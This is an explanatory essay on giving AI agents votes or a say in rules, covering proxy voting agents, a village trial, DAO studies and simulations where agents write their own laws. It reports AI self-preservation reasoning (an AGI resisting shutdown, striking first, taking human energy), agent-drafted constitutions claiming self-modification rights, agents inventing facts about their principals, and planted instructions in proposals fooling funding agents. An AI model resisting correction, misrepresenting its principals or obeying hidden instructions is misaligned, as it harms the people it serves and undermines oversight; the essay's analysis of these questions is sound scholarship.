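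Trustees would also have to work out what is good for an agent without ever having been one, whereas a child's guardian was once a child. Bradley and Saad raise the possibility of "alien harms", which humans can neither undergo nor imagine. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about sharing a society with minds that run on computers, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise hold that what is good for an AI can differ greatly from what is good for a human. A trustee who guesses wrong could cost the firms money without helping the agents. If the operator pays the trustee's salary, the trustee might also lean towards guesses that are convenient for the operator.

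### What agents know

Whatever its moral status, the bus company's agent has a record of how often the limit made it split an order or miss a bulk discount. If rule-makers need such knowledge to write good rules and don't have it, they should get it from the agents, by asking them or by reading the transaction records. They would learn less from a vote. If the agent voted "yes" to a limit of $20,000, the rule-makers still wouldn't know that $12,000 would have been enough for nearly every discount.

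A case for giving agents a vote also needs the premise that counting their votes makes the group right more often. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which majority voting does this. If nine agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the better option, and their errors are independent, the majority chooses it about 73% of the time. If all nine run on the same model and always vote alike, the majority chooses it 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

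In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft constitutions for an imagined community of agents, and concluded that the results could assist human law-makers but not replace them. For example, the models treated an agent's power to modify itself as a kind of learning and didn't work out what else would follow from it. They also tended to include provisions about humans only when instructed to. A marketplace that consults its agents should therefore expect their answers to depend heavily on what it asks them.

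Good judgement alone might not entitle an agent to a vote. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that accuracy isn't all that matters, because people also need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests and values. They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account. They are writing about tools that summarise opinions or predict how people would vote, but their point about procedures also applies to an agent whose only claim to a vote is what it knows.

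### A stake in keeping the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI systems certain rights would make humans safer. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems at least as capable as humans that can carry out long plans of their own. The argument has five steps:

1. The law treats such a system as its developer's property, and the developer will want to switch off or reprogramme one whose goals differ from its own.
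2. The system can foresee this, so it has reason to resist, and humans have reason to strike first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
3. Enforceable contracts would let both sides gain from a long series of small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine.
4. A war would end these exchanges. If they are worth more than victory, both sides have reason to keep the peace.
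5. The law should therefore let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects to end up with 40% if they fight, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. Trade makes peace more attractive still because it increases the total. Rights create a peaceful outcome that neither side has reason to abandon if it trusts the other to keep to it. Even in this model, though, they don't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack.

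Salib and Goldstein expect less from protections such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because such a right benefits the system only by making humans worse off. The system would therefore have little reason to believe that humans will keep honouring it. This is an objection to relying on protective rights for safety, which is a separate matter from the moral case for them.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that humans will remain useful. An AI system short of computer chips could keep hiring people even after it surpassed them at every task, because people don't need chips to live, but one short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive for peace fails if human labour loses its value. They also accept that an AI system could use its property to buy weapons or influence, and propose taking away its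 rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous. They still think giving AI systems rights would reduce conflict more often than increase it. That conclusion comes from a simplified model, and no one has yet tested such a bargain.

The argument also doesn't extend to voting, and Salib and Goldstein make "no strong prediction" about political rights. A vote could help AI systems defend their property against ruinous taxes, for example. But immigrants and foreign companies own property in countries where they can't vote, and few governments tax them that heavily, because it would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Salib and Goldstein do oppose rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and comprehensive privacy. Self-improvement and copying could rapidly increase the systems' power, and privacy would make that power harder for humans to judge.

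### Taking part and keeping the rules

If agents respond as people do, having a say in the rules might also make them more likely to comply. In laboratory experiments by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, groups shared a resource that their members could overuse. Groups that could talk and choose their own system of fines kept to their agreements much better than groups on which the experimenters imposed fines.

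It is far from obvious that the results on people who help make their own rules apply to agents. A person who helped draft a rule may feel bound by it, understand it better or trust the others to keep it. An agent's compliance depends on its training and instructions, and the payment software can block a $6,000 order regardless of what the agent wrote about the limit. Drafting might still help, perhaps because the agent would have the reasons for the rule in front of it, but only experiments on agents that make their own rules could show whether it does. The human results don't isolate the effect of voting, because the groups that chose their fines had also talked. In the marketplace, it may matter most whether the firms' staff comply, since they could tell an agent to split its orders to stay under the limit, and their firms already have votes.

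### Preferences that somebody designed

An agent's own vote is supposed to express something besides the wishes of its developer or its principal. But developers shape an agent's preferences in training, so giving the agent a vote may in effect give its developer one. The experiment by Ricaud and Galushko suggests how strong such preferences could be. Each of the six model families returned to its own themes in repeated sessions. For example, 50% of Z-AI's clauses concerned mental autonomy and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's. The developers may not have intended these leanings, but even unintended leanings can swing a vote. If the marketplace gave ten agents votes and seven of them ran on the same model, one change in that model's training could change seven votes at once.

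Defenders of a vote can answer that parents and schools shape people's values too. Adults don't lose the vote for turning out as their parents hoped, and Bostrom and Shulman think that designing an AI to have specific motivations isn't generally wrong. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that cultures pass on their norms through education and dialogue, but that using genetic engineering to instil particular dispositions would be more controversial. Training an agent resembles genetic engineering in its precision. It differs from both education and genetic engineering in scale, because millions of parents pull in different directions while one developer can give a million agents the same disposition.

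Asking the agent whether it accepts its preferences doesn't solve this. As Bradley and Saad point out, an agent can't consent in advance to the process that produces its consent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. Such a review might catch a developer who retrained an agent just before a vote, but the same developer would have made the earlier version.

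Designed preferences are less of a problem when agents are consulted than when they vote. When Anthropic asks Claude about its constitution, Anthropic can give the answer as little weight as the circumstances deserve. The firms in the marketplace would have to count an agent's vote in full, regardless of how the agent formed its opinion.

### Bearing the consequences

Citizens who vote for a bad law usually have to live under it, and the prospect of a loss makes many voters more careful. An agent may lack that reason for care. If the buying agent votes for a limit of $20,000 and then wastes $15,000 on the wrong discs, the bus company bears the loss. Some people would conclude that agents shouldn't vote until they can bear the consequences themselves, but this is too strong as a general principle, since a person of ninety may vote on a pension reform that starts in thirty years.

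The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give an agent something to lose, such as a deposit the marketplace could seize. The threat of seizure would deter the agent only if its goals gave it a reason to keep the money. Extra penalties also do little to deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down. Bostrom and Shulman describe a harder case, in which groups of minds would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Penalties might then have to target that goal, or the people who created the minds. For now, the bus company is much easier to penalize than its agent, which is a reason to leave the vote with the company.

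### Decisions that are hard to undo

If a marketplace gives agents votes, taking those votes away may be difficult because the agents could vote against the proposal. The same problem could arise for a whole society. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds became a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including over property rights and public spending. They could become a majority quickly, since copying a digital mind takes little more than hardware. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

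Voting rules could require creators to share their own voting power with their copies. If an agent had one vote and made 99 copies of itself, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote. This would require a way to count the copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that unequal political power can be compatible with equal moral status, because the law may need to remove the motive for mass-producing voters. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to their list, calls some of it "too conservative, too anthropomorphic". Voting may be the wrong institution for minds that can copy themselves at will.

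Shulman and Bostrom believe that humans and digital minds could both do very well. If digital minds made the economy vastly larger, even 0.01% of all resources could make humans rich. The difficulty is getting the digital minds, as the larger party, to keep to a bargain that leaves humans this share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. Designed preferences would then protect the human minority, even though they make an agent's vote suspect as an independent opinion.

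Denying agents a say could be hard to reverse too. If agents do have interests, businesses that profit from ignoring those interests will defend the existing rules. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other human groups. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, and suggest preserving copies of early systems so that people could later compensate them for restrictions that safety required at the time. The marketplace could similarly consult its agents under a rule that lapses after a year unless the firms renew it. A trial of voting would be riskier if the agents could vote on whether to renew it.

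### If agents have no interests

The four grounds for giving agents a say would differ considerably in strength if agents had no interests, meaning that nothing could be good or bad for them.

| Ground for a say | What it best supports | If agents have no interests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules bind or affect agents | Trustees and legal protection, with a vote only for an agent like Emma | Fails |
| Agents know things that rule-makers need | Consultation | Stands |
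| Agents with a stake have reason to keep the peace | Rights to make contracts, own property and sue | Stands for agents that pursue goals strategically |
| Taking part improves compliance | Consultation while people draft the rules | Depends on how agents behave |

If nothing were good or bad for AI systems, trustees would have nobody to represent, and rules against mistreating agents would lose their main purpose. The argument from safety would still apply, because Salib and Goldstein define AGI by what a system can do, and such a system could still pursue a goal for years and fight anyone who got in its way. Humans who took away its property would not wrong it, but they might start the conflict that the property was meant to prevent.

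The firms could still count agents' votes if that improved decisions, much as an engineer might take the majority reading of three sensors. They could stop whenever the results disappointed them. If they had any duty to count the votes, they would owe it to each other, not to the agents.

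## What happens when agents vote on people's behalf?

When the bus company's agent casts a proxy vote, the vote is the company's, so nobody has to decide whether the agent has interests of its own. The main risks are that the agent votes differently from how the company would have, and that nobody at the company notices. The case for proxy agents is strongest for the many minor votes that people now skip, and much weaker for votes that people would otherwise think about. Trials with real people have been small, and most of the larger numbers come from simulations.

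### How a proxy agent works

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, in which every citizen would have an AI agent as a political delegate, trained to reflect their opinions, ethical intuitions and preferences about public spending. The agents would read and vote on every bill, so a country could have direct democracy without expecting its citizens to study legislation. Owners would decide how much freedom their agents have and could decide particular matters themselves. Lavi wants the agent to be less like a political clone and more like a hired lawyer, who applies expertise to a client's interests. The sketch is deliberately simple and assumes that engineers have already solved problems such as bias and invented facts.

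Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, work out more of the machinery for a narrower case. Many people own shares through mutual funds, and the funds' managers usually vote those shares for them. Under this proposal, which nobody has yet piloted, each investor would have an agent that estimates how the investor would vote. Let x_i stand for what investor i has told the agent, and p_k for a proposal at company k. The agent produces a probability of support, π_i(x_i, p_k). The fund weights it by v_i, the investor's share of the fund's money, and adds up the results:

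$$\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i(x_i,p_k).$$

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. That choice can decide the vote. Suppose each of the ten agents in the parts marketplace thinks there is a 60% chance that its firm wants the higher spending limit. Rounding gives ten yes votes and the limit rises, while adding the unrounded probabilities gives six votes, one short of the seven required. If the firms voted for themselves, and each independently had a 60% chance of saying yes, the proposal would pass about 38% of the time.

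Developers can give a general model the principal's answers to questions as part of its instructions, or they can train a model further on the principal's past decisions. The further training may improve predictions of votes on familiar subjects but worsen them on new ones. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking open-ended questions as well as multiple choice, because a person's reasons help with cases that nobody foresaw. They also want investors to update their answers over time. An investor who spends five minutes answering questions should expect a cruder representative than one who spends two hours.

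The agent also needs a rule for when to ask. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals and funds through blockchain software. Each member's agent would learn that member's values, handle routine votes and refer only critical issues to the person (Rodrigues, 2026). This saves a lot of attention, but an agent that decides what is critical also controls what its principal sees. It would be safer for the principal to list subjects they always want to decide, and for the agent to ask as well whenever its estimate is near even. The bus company might reserve anything about deposits, and its agent would also ask a manager about the spending limit if its estimate were 60%. The agent could still vote wrongly without asking if it was confident about a subject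 that wasn't on the list.

Principals need to be able to check their agents' votes and take them back. Fulay and colleagues want the agent to report each vote with its reasons, so that the investor can correct misunderstandings. A correction helps with the next vote, but the investor may not have time to reverse the current one, because a DAO's software can carry out a decision automatically once it passes. Some DAOs have a grace period in which members can object or leave. In the bus company's case, a three-day delay before a new limit took effect would give the company a chance to withdraw its vote before another firm's agent spent $20,000 under that limit. Withdrawing the vote after that wouldn't recover the money.

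Secret ballots make it harder for principals to check how their agents voted. Buterin's plan uses cryptography and secure computing environments to protect voters' identities and private data, partly to prevent bribery and coercion. Someone who buys a vote wants proof of how it was cast, so the principal needs a way to inspect its own agent's ballot without being able to prove to a buyer how the agent voted. Lavi worries less about secrecy, arguing that people already broadcast their politics and that spreading power widely may remove the need for anonymity. This seems to dismiss the risk of retaliation too quickly. The bus company depends on the foundry for brake discs, and a foundry that lost a vote could retaliate in its next quote if it knew the bus company had voted against it.

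### Ten thousand dollars in a village

Edge Esmeralda, a gathering in Healdsburg, California, tried proxy agents with real people and a real budget in June 2026. In a plan published beforehand, its organisers expected more than 500 participants over four weeks, with about 150 on site at a time (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is a co-organiser's account, not an independent evaluation, though it describes the failures fairly frankly.

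The village had 239 personal agents, which residents used mainly to find events, dinners and people to meet. Residents sent them 4,866 recorded messages, or roughly 20 per agent, which is little information for predicting how somebody would spend a community's money. In the second week, the organisers encouraged residents to ask their usual chatbot for a summary of what it knew about them, edit the summary, and give it to their village agent.

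The money went through Simocracy, a system led by the blockchain company Protocol Labs. Residents used their agents to create "Sims", AI personas with written values, a speaking style and a constitution (a statement of what the persona stands for). There were 82 Sims and 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, the participating Sims independently assessed the proposals, wrote down their reasons and drew curves showing how much value each additional sum would add. A Sim might value the first $100 for 3D-printer filament highly and the fifth very little. An optimising program then combined the curves into an allocation of $1,000.

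A public ledger recorded the ten allocations, which totalled $10,000. The choices included printer filament, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. These allocations were the village's clearest case of agents making a collective decision with consequences. However, Cosmos Institute doesn't document the payments, so the amount paid is unknown. It also doesn't say how the organisers divided a further $10,000 in matching funds.

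No principal had to approve an allocation before it went on the ledger. The village was stricter about introductions. When two agents thought that their principals should meet, both people had to say yes before the match counted, and the median time from discovery to the second yes was 20 hours. Residents accepted 147 of the 572 introductions that the system put to them. So people turned down or ignored about three-quarters of what agents suggested when they had the choice, which makes the missing approval step for the money look like a serious omission. (A bad introduction and a bad grant are different mistakes, of course, and the residents might have approved the grants more readily.)

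Agents also wrote 469 posts on a public forum, where they worked on a "living constitution" for themselves. Cosmos Institute doesn't describe any procedure for adopting this document or anyone who had to obey it, so it seems to have been a discussion text.

In the most worrying failures, agents misrepresented their principals. One early tester praised the set-up, then found that the agent had invented a summary of who the tester was. Other agents attributed made-up ideas to their principals. These errors are more serious than a mistake about dinner times because an agent may vote based on a false belief about its principal's values. Cosmos Institute does not report how many such errors occurred.

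Cosmos Institute lists what Simocracy would need before its Sims could legitimately represent people: rules on identity, on who gets a seat and on how much each seat's vote counts, and procedures for correction, withdrawal, recusal and appeal. Recusal matters because a resident who asks for a grant may also have a Sim on the council that awards it. The village had access to World ID, a service for proving that an account belongs to a real person, but Cosmos Institute doesn't say whether Simocracy required it.

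We mostly don't know whether the Sims voted as their owners would have. One owner thought their Sim did, and another liked her Sim's temperament but corrected one of its votes. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda predicted that agents would broaden participation in decisions more than they deepened it. The trial can't confirm even that they broadened it, because there was no comparable group without agents and no human vote on the same 35 proposals. Residents might also have chosen to buy the hat without agents. For the next trial, the organisers want to compare activities that humans lead, activities that agents lead with human ratification, and a mixture of the two.

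### Speaking for yourself, or through an agent

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited Americans through an online panel with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants.

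Each participant used three methods, in random order, to help divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people. In the representative method, an agent interviewed the participant, then debated in their place. In the third method, an AI system interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

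On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI system and direct discussion for satisfaction, and 82% for fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure, and the same calculation gives 58% and 40% for the other two measures. The table shows the advantage over the single AI system in standard deviations.

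| Measure | Advantage of direct discussion | Advantage of an agent representative | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

The most encouraging result for proxy agents is that fairness ratings did not differ significantly between direct discussion and representation. Participants also generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and inaccuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Some people wanted to take part in the discussion themselves, and one complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI debaters and were glad of the help.

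Participating directly in this study meant being the only human in a group of machines, so no participant debated with other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked how agents would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but participants were guessing about something they hadn't tried. The budgets were also hypothetical, and a bus company that stood to lose $15,000 might be more concerned about how its agent performed.

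### Longer messages, more influence

Anthis and colleagues ran a separate experiment on what gives an agent influence. It involved no human participants. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents represented AI-generated personas, and the researchers randomly varied their instructions, their speaking order and the model they ran on. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one a persona wanted. With B_j for the percentage given to priority j, the similarity is

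$$100-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|B_j^{\text{persona}}-B_j^{\text{group}}\right|.$$

If a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

Personas got more of what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific percentages also helped, though exaggerating them helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the four other models, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent argued analytically or with personal stories made no significant difference.

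One agent per person doesn't guarantee equal influence if the agents negotiate before the vote. Even if the marketplace gave each firm one vote, the firm with the most talkative or most expensive agent could shape the proposal. Some fixes look simple, such as equal word limits and a random speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets but haven't tested them. Limits on length wouldn't stop a firm from telling its agent to be stubborn, and if every firm did that, the negotiation could stall.

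People may well want stubborn agents. Among the 746 human participants, those who received a less cooperative agent were more likely to prefer being represented by an agent over speaking for themselves. However, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

### Voting with the winners

DAOs seem well suited to proxy agents because they put a stream of technical proposals to their members, turnout is often well below 10%, and a few large holders of voting tokens can dominate the results. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a proposal, the forum discussion, the record of similar proposals and market data, and picks an option. They ran it on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its simulated choices matched the actual outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

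That comparison makes the agent look better than it should. When weighted by voting power, average agreement was 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for humans. Most of the votes were also barely contested, with the winning option taking 99% of the voting power in the median case.

A fair benchmark would be an agent that always votes yes, but Capponi and colleagues don't report its score. The closest they come is to separate proposals that call for a change from proposals that don't. The agent matched the outcome on 99.1% of 2,553 two-option votes in the first group and 63.7% of 398 in the second. One set of results labels this split "decision direction", which suggests that it reflects what the DAOs decided. If so, always choosing change would have matched 86.5% of these votes, compared with 94.3% for the agent. But a note to the results defines the split by what the proposal asked for, and in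 that case the score for always voting yes can't be worked out. Either way, much of the 92.5% reflects how easy the votes were to predict.

On the 156 proposals where the winner had at most 60% of the voting power, the agent's match with the outcome fell to 54.2%. It was 58.1% on the 118 of these that had two options, but that sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference from 50%. Capponi and colleagues also looked at token prices, which rose after 32% to 52% of the choices the agent endorsed and 46% to 48% of those the DAOs adopted, depending on the type of proposal. This is weak evidence of good judgement by either the agent or the DAOs.

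A deeper problem is that this score doesn't measure whether a proxy votes as its principal would. DAO-AI was closer to an adviser than a proxy, because it represented nobody and was told to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. A faithful proxy for someone in the minority should lose often. If seven firms in the marketplace support a higher limit and three oppose it, an agent that voted yes for all ten would match the outcome every time, but three of those votes would be the opposite of what the firms wanted. To test a proxy, researchers have to compare its votes with its own principal's, preferably on issues where the principal disagrees with most people.

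Outside simulations, agents rarely take part in governance. In *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025, updated with data to 1 September 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues classified 855 blockchain projects involving AI agents. Of the 750 with usable descriptions, 44 mentioned governance and an agent in the same sentence. Shen and colleagues read all 44 and found that in 23, the project's token gave its human holders voting rights and the agent was only the product. Another 11 described rules for controlling agents. Only 10 described agents as participants in governance, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr and a set of debating "AI politicians".

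Excluding one general-purpose blockchain whose description mentions agentic organisations only vaguely, those projects were worth $50 million, about 0.3% of the value of everything classified. The count of 10 relies on projects' descriptions of themselves, which tend to be optimistic. It could also miss some cases, because a survey of AI projects wouldn't include an ordinary DAO that lets a member delegate votes to an agent. The ratio of 10 in 855 is not an estimate of the share of DAOs that use voting agents.

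Buterin has also warned against letting AI make funding decisions. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, he expected applicants to hide instructions in as many places as they could, telling the system to give them all the money. Using personal agents avoids putting one system in charge of the treasury, but the agents still have to read applicants' proposals. If many of them share a model, one well-crafted proposal might fool them all.

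### Higher turnout and lost deliberation

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but they think proxy agents are worth experimenting with. They concede that elected politicians often represent their voters badly and that an agent might track its principal's preferences more faithfully. Their objections are mainly about what would be missing even if the agents predicted votes perfectly.

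One objection is that people accept defeat more readily when they can see how the procedure produced it, and nobody can inspect a language model's reasoning the way they can recount ballots. The strength of this objection depends on what the model does. In the marketplace, anyone can check that seven of ten proxy votes were yes. They can't see how each agent chose its vote, but that is a matter between the agent and the firm that sent it. The objection is much stronger against the design that Anthis and colleagues tested, in which a language model also wrote the final budget, so participants whose priorities lost had no count to check.

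Lazar and Manuali also argue that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and that people don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine. Cosmos Institute accepts much of this. A person with an agent may be better represented while reading fewer proposals, hearing fewer opposing arguments and feeling less responsible for the result. Fulay and colleagues reply that most small shareholders don't take part now. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible in the pilot signed up. An agent would therefore displace little participation, and it might create some by pointing out the few votes that touch on an investor's values. It could also lead investors to stop following the votes themselves, a risk Fulay and colleagues take seriously. Only a pilot that tracks people over several years would show which effect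 is larger.

An agent that works from an initial interview treats its principal's views as fixed, even though people can change their minds. Lazar and Manuali think repeated interviews could solve this, but they don't think interviews can replace the experience of dealing with people who disagree and coming to see the matter from their side. A study by Anthis and colleagues offers limited evidence on this. Participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent had represented them, so people's views still shifted when an agent spoke for them. But some of the shift may only reflect people answering the same question twice, a larger shift isn't necessarily a better one, and the opponents in both cases were machines.

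The agents may also have been too agreeable. In an earlier round of 1,000 simulated deliberations on open-ended policy, they reached agreement at the first opportunity every time. The researchers then had them divide a fixed budget instead, because that forced somebody to lose. Lazar and Manuali similarly criticize experiments of this kind in general for having participants calmly discuss questions that don't affect their own interests, since almost any procedure looks good in those conditions.

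Their last objection is that voting through agents loses knowledge, because political argument brings out facts that would otherwise stay hidden and sometimes leads participants to options nobody had considered. A clerk at the foundry who reads the proposed limit might realise that buyers could get round it by splitting orders. An agent that knows only that the foundry favours higher limits will vote yes and miss the problem. Fulay and colleagues hope that agents will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each proposal. If that worked, it would recover some of what deliberation provides, but it would also make the agent much harder to check. When an agent disagreed with its investor, it could be mistaken, or it could be correctly predicting what the investor would think on reflection. They suggest asking investors to confirm such conclusions, which is sensible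 but uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

How much these losses matter depends on what people would do without an agent. The DAO-AI data include 890 proposals from a single DAO, Balancer. Hardly anyone will study that many, so most members would not vote without a proxy. The parts marketplace, by contrast, changes its spending limit perhaps once a year, and ten managers could each spend an hour on it. Sending agents instead would save ten hours, but the firms might miss the conversation in which someone mentions split orders.

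Higher turnout can also weaken safeguards that rely on people's inertia. Many organisations require a minimum turnout, or quorum, so that a few members can't pass a major change while the rest aren't paying attention. If agents vote automatically, every proposal meets the quorum and the safeguard disappears. Lavi worries that voters with no responsibility for the outcome might be capricious, and would have separate mechanisms for laws of different orders, as constitutions do now. The marketplace could do this by treating silence differently depending on the proposal. If a firm doesn't respond to its agent's proposed vote within three days, its silence could count as approval of that vote on a routine change to the limit, but as an abstention on a change to who may vote.

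## What happens when agents write and amend their own rules?

Proxy agents vote on rules that people can revoke. Some researchers have let agents propose, approve and amend the rules of their own community, but only in simulations without people. The agents had little trouble writing workable rules, but they rarely passed a rule that would make an agent lose its place. The results varied widely with the agents' model and the wording of their instructions.

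### Constitutions that bind nobody

In the simplest experiment, agents only produce a constitution. Ricaud and Galushko held 40 simulated assemblies in April 2026 and asked each to set out the basic rights, duties and prohibitions of an AI nation in a virtual world. One model played every character in an assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a communitarian. The characters drafted articles separately, reacted to the pooled drafts and made closing arguments. One character, the secretary, then wrote the constitution, and the others voted on it clause by clause.

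All 40 assemblies banned "digital slavery", and 38 made rules about ending an agent. Many also guaranteed a minimum amount of computing power. In 35 assemblies, the agents wrote rules on consent to modification, some of which covered situations that human law has never had to address, such as restoring an agent to an earlier version. Of the 49 clauses about agents altering themselves, 41 made it a right and none banned it.

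The models described institutions in much less detail. Of the 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specify who may do it, and 27 require due process or something similar without specifying who judges the case. A few clauses are more specific. One caps the computing power an agent may use to copy itself at 2% of its daily allocation, and requires approval from 70% of the "resource-stewards" for any copying beyond routine maintenance. Thirteen of the 40 constitutions include provisions about humans. Even when the virtual world was open to human visitors, only nine of 20 assemblies wrote anything about them.

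The votes are weak evidence that the agents had considered the text carefully. In half of the assemblies, Ricaud and Galushko added an authoritarian character whose job was to oppose the others, yet with two of the six models this character still voted for every clause. Speaking order also mattered. The software ran the characters in alphabetical order of their file names, so an expert on digital rights always proposed first. That expert supplied 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters.

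### Simulations with consequences

Nobody lived under these constitutions, so they can't show whether agents would keep or repair such rules. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents face the consequences of overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery that collapses if they don't limit their catch, but they don't write binding laws. Later studies added leaders, reputations and punishments. In *From Swords to Syntax* (2025), for instance, Dante took up the question behind Elinor Ostrom's laboratory experiments by comparing agents in a commons with and without sanctions. Rehm (2026) points out in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that the experimenter in these studies chooses the institution or limits what it can be.

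Project Sid (2024), from the company Altera, put agents in the video game Minecraft, partly to find out whether they could follow and change collective rules. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press report, 30 agents all told to survive and build a village took up 15 kinds of work, including farming, mining and guarding, in 20-minute runs. When the researchers switched off the component that inferred other agents' intentions, the division of labour became unstable. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues describe Project Sid's governance as "soft norms", in contrast to their own simulation, where a vote can irreversibly change the world.

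### One round in the fishery

Rehm, a researcher at Meta, extended GovSim so that agents write the laws themselves and software enforces them. In this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. Each agent decides how many fish to catch. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.
2. The agents discuss what rules they need.
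3. Each agent may propose one law, written as a short program in the language Python. It may also propose to amend or repeal an existing law.
4. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the fishery. If the program breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating resources from nothing, its author has two chances to repair it.
5. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of each law and the changes it would make immediately, and a majority is enough to pass it.
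6. Laws that pass run automatically in every later round until the agents change or repeal them.
7. The agents record their memories of the round.

If the lake holds F fish before the catch, the five agents together take H of them, and the lake has room for K fish in the next round, the next round starts with

$$F_{\text{next}} = \min\{K,\ 2(F-H)\}.$$

A lake filled to its capacity of 100 fish can supply 50 a round indefinitely, because the 50 that remain double back to 100. Each agent needs seven fish a round. An agent whose catch and savings total less than seven starves and leaves the game for good.

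The agents hold collective-choice rights here, since they can propose, approve and repeal operational rules such as catch limits. They can't change the majority requirement or the number of laws each may propose. They can still change who votes, because a law may remove an agent from the game, along with its vote.

### Plenty and scarcity

Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, testing eight models from four developers with five runs per model in each condition. A group succeeded if it completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

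| Condition | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 21 of 40 runs | 30 of 40 runs |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 2 of 40 runs | 2 of 40 runs |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 0 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs |

Under abundance, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%. If laws made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the probability to 21%, so the result is suggestive at best. It also depends a good deal on one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all five runs without laws and succeeded in four with them, which accounts for four of the nine additional successes. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

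The comparison doesn't show whether agents comply better with rules they helped to make, as people did in Ostrom's experiments. Testing this would require a third set of groups under similar laws that someone else had imposed.

Under fatal scarcity the advantage disappeared. A full lake then yields 28 fish a round, exactly enough for four agents, so removing one agent early could have saved the rest. In these runs the agents proposed 118 laws that would immediately remove named agents, but 91 of these would have removed two or more at once, and only one of the 91 passed. Agents due to leave voted for such laws 6% of the time, and those due to stay 18% of the time.

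The law that passed exiled four of the five agents, including its author, and left one. Rehm's measure counts starvation but not exile, so this was the only run under fatal scarcity that counted as a success, with the community surviving "intact".

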